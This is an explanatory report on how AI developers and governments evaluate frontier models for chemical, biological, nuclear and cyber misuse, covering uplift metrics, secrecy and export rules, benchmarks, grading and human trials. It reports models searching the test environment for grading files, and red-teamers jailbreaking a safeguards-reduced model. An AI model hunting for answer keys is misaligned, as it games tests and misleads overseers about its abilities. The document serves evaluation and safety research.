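# How AI developers and governments test frontier models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber misuse when much of the evidence is secret

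## What the tests measure and which secrecy rules apply

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest Claude models from Anthropic or GPT models from OpenAI. Before releasing one, the developer usually checks whether it could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or break into computer networks. Company staff do much of this testing, and hired specialists and government bodies in the United States and Britain also do some. The people best placed to judge whether an answer is dangerous are often not allowed to discuss it, and the details that would let an outsider check a result could also help an attacker.

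### Red-teaming, threat models and uplift

In red-teaming, experts probe a model as an adversary would, to find what harmful help it can give. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) is an early public account of the practice in biology. Over six months, the company and biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get its model to provide information about acquiring and designing biological weapons.

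The testers began with a threat model, a scenario that specifies who would cause harm, with what skills and resources, and where a model would help. For its threat model, Anthropic asked what kind of information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. The scenario determines what counts as a bad result. One alarming paragraph from a model may mean little, because causing harm often requires combining many correct pieces of information, and an attacker can't proceed if the model gets most of them wrong.

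The experts worked through a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that cover the public product. Testers call a model like this "safeguards-off" because its refusals and filters have been reduced or removed. The 2023 version kept some refusals, since the experts still had to learn to "jailbreak" it by wording requests to get past them. Testers use such models because a refusal teaches them about the safeguards but almost nothing about the model's knowledge. Safeguards can fail, so developers want to assess the two separately.

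The tests are ultimately meant to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. A model that correctly explains how a disease spreads gives no uplift to someone who already owns a textbook that explains it. If $p_1$ is the chance that a given person succeeds with the model and $p_0$ is the chance that the same person succeeds without it, testers can state uplift as a difference, $p_1 - p_0$, or a ratio, $p_1/p_0$. The choice matters because the same difference can correspond to very different ratios. Suppose 20 novices in 100 could finish a task with a search engine and 30 could with a model. The difference is ten percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. If the model instead raised the number from 1 to 11, the difference would still be ten points, but the ratio would be 11.

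The baseline matters at least as much. A graduate student starts from a higher $p_0$ than a beginner, and $p_0$ rises for everybody once a capable model is freely available, so the same new model can produce large uplift against one baseline and hardly any against another. Anthropic used internet access alone as its baseline. It concluded in 2023 that, relative to that baseline, a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor and make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It judged both effects "likely small today" but thought the risk might become real within two or three years. It published no figures and called a comparison with a search engine an important future experiment, so its conclusion is better read as expert judgement than as a measurement of uplift.

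### Classified information

Four kinds of restriction bear on this work, and they differ in who imposes them and whom they bind.

The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), usually known as Executive Order 13526, sets the ordinary American rules on official secrets. An official with the proper authority may classify information only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it. The information must also fall in a listed category, such as the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The expected damage determines whether the information is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, officials must leave it unclassified.

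The ownership condition leaves most of a company's own work outside the classification system. A biologist at an AI company who writes a frightening test question from her own knowledge has not created a classified document. But if the company is working for the government and produces something that seems to need classifying, it must protect the material and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

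A person can see classified information only if they have a clearance (a favourable decision on eligibility), have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know that information. A company can let cleared employees work with it under government-approved protections, but cannot copy it into its ordinary test suite, show it to uncleared colleagues or print it in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. These restrictions still apply if the information leaks. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that they do not reveal separately. A government list of test questions could therefore be secret even if every question came from public sources, because the selection would show what the government thinks matters.

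### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which created a category called Restricted Data. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whether a weapons laboratory or an undergraduate produced it, while other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

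Zhang and Henderson's main precedent is a 1979 case. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced together an account of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public material, and the government persuaded a federal judge to temporarily stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing it. The government conceded that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had disclosed in combination before. Language models routinely combine scattered sources, and Zhang and Henderson think a court could well treat a model's answer the same way. They add that the files of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, might themselves be Restricted Data if users can retrieve the information from them. They are arguing by analogy from one preliminary injunction, which they acknowledge is not binding.

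The Energy Department's working rules are also narrower than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and may not delegate the decision, and the department must then announce in the Federal Register that a decision has been made. When officials classify new information, they must consider factors including whether knowledgeable people already know it and whether it would help a state or a terrorist group build a weapon. Detailed weapon designs are presumptively secret, while basic physics and most information about civilian power reactors are presumptively open. A developer whose model helps with reactor-physics homework therefore faces no legal problem. For less clear-cut answers,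 a developer has no way to tell whether the information is secret, because the guides that officials use to decide are themselves restricted.

Access to Restricted Data requires an Energy Department clearance. Private organisations can obtain access permits, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding of Restricted Data* these never extend to Top Secret material. The permits cover data "applicable to civil uses of atomic energy", according to the rule reproduced by FindLaw, so they are of little use to a company that wants to test for weapons knowledge.

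### Export-controlled technical data

Export controls, by contrast, can cover information that is not secret. An American company may hold and use this information but needs permission to share it with certain foreigners. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes the two sets of rules that apply. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses, including information needed to produce listed pathogens and toxins. The State Department runs the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes.

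The EAR and the ITAR both include a "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A red-teamer in Washington who sends results to a British colleague in California may have exported them to Britain. The rule affects AI testing because many of the leading biosecurity experts are not American. Under the EAR, a company can share certain biological information without a licence with nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological proliferation. The ITAR has exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but they don't cover biological agents. A first licence under either regime can take a month or more, while developers often want an evaluation finished in weeks. They can wait, restrict the work to US persons and lose expertise,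 or take the legal risk.

Neither regime covers information that is already public, so a model trained on the public internet is often exempt. But a model can combine public sources into guidance that appears in none of them, and giving that guidance to one user does not make it public. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security, describes a test in which researchers from the Law Reform Institute, a legal research group, put plain questions, with no jailbreaks, to models from four leading US developers. An ITAR specialist judged that every model produced information likely to be controlled in at least one category of military equipment. The researchers did not build anything to check the answers, so the test is better evidence of legal exposure than of danger.

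It is hard to say how much export rules have hampered testing. Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a developer that dropped or shortened a test because of them. They do point to OpenAI's October 2025 request to the White House for general authorisations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which suggests the problem is real. They also concede that liability for what a released model tells foreign users gives developers a reason to test. In the meantime, companies can use technology control plans, long familiar in the defence industry, under which they screen staff, limit access and log what people ask internal models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends deeper vetting for anyone who runs weapons or cyber evaluations. The same article describes how abruptly the rules can change. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence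 before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including its own foreign staff, until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

### Information hazards

The last kind of restriction, on information hazards, is mostly self-imposed. An information hazard is true, unclassified information that could help someone do harm if published. No clearance system covers it, so developers decide what to hold back. The closest thing to a common standard is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, issued in March 2025.

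The Forum sorts information about a biological evaluation by who should see it. The public should get the research question, the general method, the main findings and the limitations, plus an example question with hazardous details removed. Fully specified threat models and detailed methods should go only to trusted networks of government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. Specific weaknesses in a model and private question sets should stay with the few parties who need them in order to act. Members disagreed about whether to publish the details of elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. Many experts wanted them public because a low score means little if readers don't know how hard the testers tried, but the Forum kept them within the trusted networks.

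The tiers also depend on the test result. Some experts want more disclosure when a developer reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while a developer whose model has crossed a threshold may publish little beyond the overall risk level. There is a sensible reason for this, but outsiders may learn less about the models of greatest concern than about any others.

### Why neither side can grade the answers alone

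A developer can run its model as often as it likes, and for biology it can hire scientists to mark the answers, though they may not know what governments know about past weapons programmes. Answers about nuclear weapons are harder to mark. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* forbids anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature. A private transcript may not strictly be open literature, but the reason for the rule applies equally, because each mark, right or wrong, reveals something, and a series of marks would help a reader work out the truth. A cleared physicist therefore cannot simply grade a model's answers for a company.

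The government employs people who know the answers to classified questions, but the models belong to companies, which guard them closely and run them on their own computers. Officials who typed classified questions into an ordinary commercial service would disclose them to the company. Testers must therefore either run the model on a secure, government-approved system or leave the secrets out of the test. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, tested a Claude model in a Top Secret environment in 2024. Anthropic disclosed none of the findings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

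Publishing a test lets anyone rerun it, but people could also learn the dangerous skills it measures. Good questions concentrate on the steps where an attacker would get stuck, so the questions alone show which steps matter, and the answer key is more dangerous to publish because it can show how to get past them.

### From voluntary promises to classified testing

Government testing began as a promise by companies. On July 21, 2023, five days before Anthropic published its red-teaming account, the company joined commitments announced at the White House that included internal and external security testing of AI systems, with biosecurity and cybersecurity among the main concerns. Anthropic also called for new, impartial third parties able to handle sensitive information. In August 2024 it and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release. (This Commerce Department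 centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025, and has gone by CAISSI since autumn 2026.)

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 gave the Safety Institute voluntary, unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and gave classified testing to agencies that already held the secrets. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could help with hacking. The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, had the same 120 days to seek a way to test for nuclear and radiological risks using Restricted Data. It was then to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Its testers would examine models largely as they came and, where appropriate, after modifications that might improve their performance. The plan also covered the legal and technical means of moving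 companies' models into government facilities.

Less was required for chemical and biological weapons. Agencies had 210 days to write a roadmap for classified evaluations, and the Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project. The roadmap was to consider, among other issues, how to keep others from mistaking these evaluations for work on offensive weapons. Developers' participation was voluntary throughout.

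President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), mainly aims to speed up military and intelligence use of AI. It offers "willing" companies partnerships that may include joint red-team exercises and help vetting staff. The published text has no counterpart to the chemical and biological roadmap, although it provides for a classified annex. Three days earlier, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* had directed agencies to build a classified benchmark for hacking.

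## Building biological and chemical tests from a threat scenario

Testers start from a threat scenario because they can't ask a model to help make a weapon and then check whether the weapon works. They choose an actor and a harm, find the stages where such people usually fail, and pick a safer task that needs similar skills to one of those stages. Then they decide whose performance to compare with the model's, get the model to do the task as well as it can, and grade the results. A poor choice at any step can make a score look alarming or reassuring for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

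### Choosing an actor, a stage and a proxy task

Most benchmarks record only whether a model can do a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that testers should start from the threat model and specify which bottleneck the AI model weakens and how that changes the attack. The attack might become faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide, or require less expertise.

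Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes two thresholds, each based on a different actor. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known weapon. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that wants a novel weapon and would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A question about routine laboratory virology may matter a great deal when testing for CB-1 but is almost useless for CB-2, because the team already employs people who know the answer. Anthropic treats the newer Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

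Testers then divide the route to the harm into stages and look for those where the chosen actor usually gets stuck. A model's skill at a stage hardly changes the outcome if people already pass that stage without help. Where the obstacle is a gap in knowledge or planning, a model can plausibly fill it with text. Text helps less when the difficulty is obtaining materials or working with them.

For the stage they have chosen, testers look for a proxy task, which is safer than the dangerous one but needs similar skills. For example, Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had models predict which altered versions of a harmless virus, used to carry gene therapies, would assemble correctly. Dyno had never published the sequences, so Anthropic could be fairly sure that the answers were not in any model's training data. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use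 Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the research organisation RAND in which models wrote instructions for common laboratory techniques. Another RAND project tested whether AI agents, models that can use tools and take many steps by themselves, could pick the right specialised biology software for a design problem.

Safer proxies usually resemble the real stage less closely. A test on a harmless virus may need the same reasoning as a test on a dangerous one, but the dangerous virus could have quirks that few people have written about. Testers can rarely measure how much this difference matters, because that would require running the dangerous task.

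### Setting a baseline

Question sets usually come with an expert baseline. For example, SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit that writes many of the tests now in use, has specialists answer questions in their own fields and publishes their scores. This baseline is easy to understand, and a model that beats it clearly has uncommon knowledge. But it doesn't measure uplift, because a model can outscore a virologist and still be of little use to a beginner who can't tell which of its answers matter.

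Developers can also compare a new model with models that people already have. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection AI, compares 13 open-weight models, including Beam itself. Reflection AI concludes that releasing Beam would not materially add to the biological weapons risk that comparable open models already pose. This comparison makes sense for a single release, since withholding Beam would not remove its competitors from the internet. But over many releases, if each developer compares its model with the one before it, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total climbs.

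### Eliciting the model's best work

Elicitation starts with removing refusals, which can hide what a model can do. Anthropic ran its automated tests on a version of Claude Opus 5 without safeguards and on several snapshots saved during training, then reported the highest score on each test. This biases the results slightly upwards, which is better in a safety test than underestimating the model's abilities.

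Small technical faults can also hide a model's ability. On three question sets, some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, and the scoring software would have treated their answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring. The company also ran every model at its highest reasoning setting and ran each automated test three times.

A model can score much higher when it is allowed several attempts. On one DNA-design task, Beam averaged 27.9%, but its score rose to 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three tries at each target. The higher figure applies to an actor who can recognise the best of the three designs, and the average is a closer guide for anyone else.

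Testers who are skilled at eliciting a model's abilities may get more from it than an attacker would. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. A one-shot test of a model can therefore overestimate what a beginner will achieve with it, though it can also underestimate what a patient user will achieve by asking follow-up questions.

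### Grading the answers

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to grade, but guessing can inflate the scores. SecureBio reduces this problem by giving four to ten statements per question and awarding credit only if the model selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. A model that judges nine of ten statements correctly also scores zero, which is partly why experts' scores on these tests look surprisingly low.

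Human specialists are the natural choice for grading free-form answers, but expert marking is often slow and expensive, so Persaud and colleagues automated it. For one set of advanced biology questions, Reflection AI used a jury of three language models, which compared each answer with an expert-written explanation and marking guide and decided by majority vote. A jury like this can mark thousands of answers overnight, but it can also make the same mistakes as the models it is marking, especially on problems where a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one.

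A marking guide for a dangerous task can itself be an information hazard. Reflection AI and the consultancy Nemesys Insights faced this problem when they designed a guide for grading written plans against 14 weighted indicators. Meeting individual indicators accounts for 80% of the score, and how far a plan progresses through the stages in order accounts for the other 20%. They left out several key indicators so that the guide would not teach readers what a successful plan needs. This was sensible, but a plan could earn full marks and still lack something essential.

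Models may also look for information about how they are graded. In a DNA-design task, Reflection AI found that Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, searched the test environment for files about grading the most. Neither found anything that helped. If either had found an answer key, its score would not have measured its ability in biology.

### What each format can show

Expert red-teaming gives the most detailed evidence. Specialists can follow up on a suspicious answer, notice an error that a marking guide would miss, and judge whether a plan would work in a laboratory. The results are hard to repeat because they depend heavily on which experts take part and how well those experts use the model.

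An exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows what experts can add. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of teams that worked with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The same estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Yet no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and cited papers that were only loosely relevant, faults that a multiple-choice test would have missed. Mowshowitz, who reviews each new system card, complains that Anthropic doesn't specify how high a result would trigger its next threshold.

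Question sets, at the other extreme, are cheap and give every model the same questions, so scores are easy to compare, but they mostly measure knowledge. The best-known example in biology is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory virology, particularly troubleshooting, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, of which 172 need images. On the other 107, the best model Reflection AI tested scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. Anthropic ran the test with images and reported 59% for Claude Opus 5, against an expert average of 22.1%. The two runs used different questions, so their scores don't show which model is better.

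Chemistry has had fewer tests of this kind. Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons on Claude Opus 5, and all its automated tests in this area were biological. In October 2026, the data and evaluation company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark that partly fills this gap. Scale built it under a research agreement with CAISSI, and the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The company keeps the questions private so that models can't learn the answers.

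DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemists wrote them so that the same request could come from a graduate student or from someone planning harm. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50% and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% unaided and about 48% with a model. Because they already had training, the result is more relevant to Anthropic's first actor than to someone with none. The gain was also measured on questions and may not carry over to a laboratory.

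Scale also used DualChem to check whether models refuse risky questions. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Sehwag found only a weak connection between spotting a risk and refusing. On this evidence, developers can't assume that a model that correctly flags dangerous questions will decline them. The models' ratings of how serious each risk was also agreed poorly with the experts' ratings.

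In open-ended planning tasks, the model has to connect several steps, and an early mistake can ruin the later ones. Anthropic developed two long virology tasks of this kind with SecureBio and two consultancies, Deloitte and Signature Science. It treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. These tasks are closer to what an attacker would need to do than isolated questions are. Their grading is the weak point, because nobody carries out the plans and the score reflects only how correct they look.

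Automated design tasks avoid some of this uncertainty. An agent gets software, data and a time limit, and produces a design that a program can check. In one SecureBio task with ten DNA targets, an attempt must pass all four of the program's checks. In a Dyno task, models analyse measurements of RNA sequences and design better sequences. Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Claude Opus 5 beat the 75th percentile of those people at both prediction and design.

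Such tasks are objective but narrow, and two models with similar scores can behave very differently on longer work. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests. Anthropic then had each model plan a 24-hour protein-design campaign with a goal of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one try and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few for a firm ranking, but they show a weakness that the shorter tests had missed.

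### Which tests still distinguish between models

A test is saturated when models do so well that evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart, or to answer the question it was built for. Recent scores show that these are different problems.

| Test | Best score reported | Human comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text-only questions | 56.4% | Experts: 21.1% | Reflection AI |
| VCT, with images | 59% | Experts: 22.1% | Anthropic |
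| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | Median expert: below 31% | Reflection AI |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 59.3% | Median expert: below 33% | Reflection AI |
| World-Class Biology | 47.9% | Average PhD biologist: below 14% | Reflection AI |
| DualChem | about 67% | Chemistry graduates: about 32% | Sehwag |
| DNA design, ten targets | 100% | None | Reflection AI |

The DNA-design task is saturated. Three of the 13 open-weight models passed every scored attempt, and 11 solved all ten targets at least once in three tries. The task can still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but it can't rank the strong ones.

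Models have not reached the ceiling on any question set in the table, but most of the sets have already shown whether a model knows more than a specialist. Every model that Reflection AI tested on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test beat the expert reference, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other. Models passed experts earlier in chemistry. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that, by July 2025, every frontier model tested scored well above human experts on a set of proxy questions about chemical weapons.

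Test builders can respond with harder questions or finer measurements. Anthropic added new measures to the RNA task after the original ones stopped clearly showing the differences between recent models. Building a new test takes longer. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, notes that the newest automated test for CB-2 known to its reviewers dated from May 2026.

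### Why a fail is stronger evidence than a pass

Suppose that a weapon requires some skill, that the actor lacks it, and that the proxy task is an easier use of the same skill. If the model fails the proxy despite good elicitation, it probably can't supply the skill for the harder real task, so the actor can't complete this route to the harm, whatever else the model can do. Passing the proxy doesn't show that the actor would succeed with the model's help, because the real stage may be harder and the actor must still complete every other stage. Anthropic accordingly calls its design tests an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", of the ability to design new biological sequences.

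A model's failure on a test does not rule out the danger if the actor can do the tested stage without the model, buy the result from someone else, or take a route that avoids the stage. The same is true if the testers gave up too early. These tests also become less useful as models improve, because a test can only rule out a danger while some models still fail it.

An invented example shows how much can remain after a pass. Suppose an attack has five stages, that a certain kind of attacker has a 0.3 chance of passing each one, and that the stages are independent, so that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at another. The overall chance is

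$$0.3^5 = 0.00243,$$

or about 0.24%. Now suppose a model raises the chance at two stages to 0.6 and does nothing for the other three:

$$0.6^2 \times 0.3^3 = 0.00972,$$

or about 0.97%. The model has made success four times as likely, and the attacker still fails about 99 times in 100.

A company could quote the fourfold increase to sound an alarm, or the rise of less than three-quarters of a percentage point to reassure people. Testers have a practical reason to prefer the ratio, because they can estimate it without knowing how hard the three unaided stages are. Those stages cancel out when testers divide one result by the other, leaving $(0.6/0.3)^2 = 4$. The absolute figure requires a probability for every stage, and for some stages nobody has a good estimate.

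For a decision about release, however, the absolute increase should count for more, multiplied by the number of people likely to try and the harm each success would do. With ten attackers like the one in the example, the expected number of successes rises from 0.024 to 0.097, and with a thousand it rises from 2.4 to 9.7, although the ratio is four in both cases. Even the smaller increase might be unacceptable if one success could start a pandemic, but it might not justify withholding a useful model if the weapon could hurt only a few people. CB-1 concerns models that can "significantly help" an attacker, but doesn't specify whether the relative or the absolute increase counts.

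The assumption of independence probably makes the example understate the risk. People who are good at one stage tend to be good at others, so in a group of mixed skill, more attackers would pass all five stages than the average probabilities imply. Real attackers can also try again. With two tries at each stage, the unaided chance per stage rises from 0.3 to 0.51, and the chance of passing all five rises from 0.24% to about 3.5%.

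### The objection that proxies miss hands-on skill

Critics can point out that nearly all of these tests happen on a screen. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, working equipment and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, and a question set measures none of these. There is good evidence that this matters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 5.2% of novices with a model completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was well within what chance could produce, even though models of that period already did well on biology benchmarks.

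Defenders of proxies can reply that they are cheap and repeatable. Reflection AI could run the same automated tests three times on each of 13 models, which would be impractical with laboratory volunteers. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with automated tasks alone because it judged that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos 5. Repeating a test also shows how scores change from one model to the next. On the VCT, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47% and Opus 5 scored 59%.

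The other part of the reply is that proxies err towards caution. This is true of hands-on skill, because a tester who assumes an attacker could carry out a correct written answer will overestimate the danger more often than not. But proxies can also underestimate the danger. Poor elicitation lowers scores, and Anthropic warns that its short tests may miss risks from general improvements that make biological research more productive.

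Proxies are therefore most useful for deciding which models need more expensive scrutiny. This works well while some models pass and others fail. Once nearly every new model passes, a cautious proxy flags them all, and the developer must either apply strong safeguards to every model or pay for trials with people.

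## Measuring uplift with human participants

A trial with people is the most direct way to measure uplift. Testers give one group a model and internet access, give a comparable group only internet access, and compare how many people in each group succeed at the same task. These trials are slow and expensive, and most have been small. People with models have done far better than people without them on most written and computer-based biology tasks, but the two groups did about equally well in the one large laboratory trial.

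### How a controlled trial works

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the most thorough public uplift study with human participants from June 26 to August 22, 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the study's design in enough detail to show the purpose of each safeguard against error.

Recruitment depends on the threat model. Active Site wanted novices, so it advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. It paid its 153 participants an hourly wage, plus a bonus for completing the study. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Because many knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience, they are a fair stand-in for the people with basic technical training described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold,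 but a poor one for people with no scientific education.

Random assignment should spread the volunteers' talent and motivation about equally across both arms. An independent statistician used a public, tamper-evident source of random numbers to place 77 people in the model arm and 76 in the internet arm. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course on using language models, and both arms could search the web. The model arm could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their classifiers (separate AI systems that sort conversations into concerning and benign) switched off.

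To keep the arms separate, Active Site blocked AI tools on the internet arm's devices and network, including AI summaries in search results, along with email and chat apps. In exit surveys, four of the 76 people in the internet arm still said they had occasionally used AI to study. Excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

Participants always know whether they have a model, but the people who grade their work don't need to. Active Site's volunteers labelled their samples with secret codes, and two coordinators who took no part in grading collected the samples and mixed the two arms together before anyone measured them. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the passing mark for one task because the supplies they had provided made the original mark unrealistic. They did this before they found out who had been in which arm, so readers have less reason to suspect that the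 change was meant to favour one arm.

The primary outcome is the one result that researchers choose in advance to judge a trial by. A team that measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, should expect one false positive on average. Active Site set five harmless tasks that together resemble a virology workflow. Before the participants started, it registered its primary outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. It counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not finishing, because excluding them could have made a group look better if its weakest members were the ones who left.

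### Calculating uplift from the results

A trial supplies numbers for both measures of uplift, the difference and the ratio. If $x_1$ of the $n_1$ people with the model succeed, and $x_0$ of the $n_0$ people without it, the success rates are $\hat{p}_1 = x_1/n_1$ and $\hat{p}_0 = x_0/n_0$, which give

$$D = \hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_0, \qquad R = \frac{\hat{p}_1}{\hat{p}_0}.$$

Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so someone with a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The odds ratio is close to $R$ when success is rare, but can be much larger when success is common. If a model raises the success rate from 50% to 75%, $R$ is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 3.

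All of these are estimates, because a different set of volunteers would have produced different counts. An invented trial shows how much this can matter. Put 75 people in each arm, and let 8 succeed with the model and 5 without it. The rates are 10.7% and 6.7%, so $D$ is 4 percentage points and $R$ is 1.6. Statisticians usually work out the uncertainty of a ratio on a logarithmic scale, where its standard error is approximately

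$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{x_1}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{x_0}-\frac{1}{n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{8}-\frac{1}{75}+\frac{1}{5}-\frac{1}{75}} \approx 0.546.$$

The natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.470. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.60 to 1.54, which converts back to an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of 0.55 to 4.7. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of trials.) The model might have cut the success rate almost in half or more than quadrupled it. Because the trial can't rule out either no effect or a large one, reporting "no uplift" or a 60% improvement would go beyond the data.

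The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The fractions 1/8 and 1/5 make up most of the sum, and the 137 people who failed add very little precision. A trial ten times as large with the same success rates would narrow the interval to between 1.14 and 2.24. Testers would need roughly 770 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 6.7% to 10.7% at the usual 5% significance level. Nobody has run a laboratory trial near that size.

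### What the laboratory trial found

Active Site's real result resembles the invented one. Four of the 77 people in the model arm (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The ratio of the model arm's completion rate to the internet arm's was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

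The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, expecting 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm to finish. They calculated that about 75 people per arm would give them a 90% chance of detecting a gap that size. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the model arm. The tasks were harder than almost anyone had expected, and 6.6% of the internet arm finished. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise to about 12%.

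Active Site writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that its result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect". Whether this is right depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. A rough calculation from the counts puts the difference between −9 and +6 percentage points, which firmly rules out the gain of 21.6 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%, that the trial's designers had planned for. But that gain is also a ratio of 2.15, which the trial does not rule out because the interval for the ratio runs up to 2.62. The models clearly did not make most novices competent virologists, but they could have doubled a small number of successes, and the trial would probably have missed it.

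The other results suggest a modest benefit. The model arm had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap among the later tasks was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model arm and 55.3% of the internet arm succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance ($P = 0.059$). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. This comparison is weaker, however, because it excludes the people who left, who may have done so for different reasons in the two arms.

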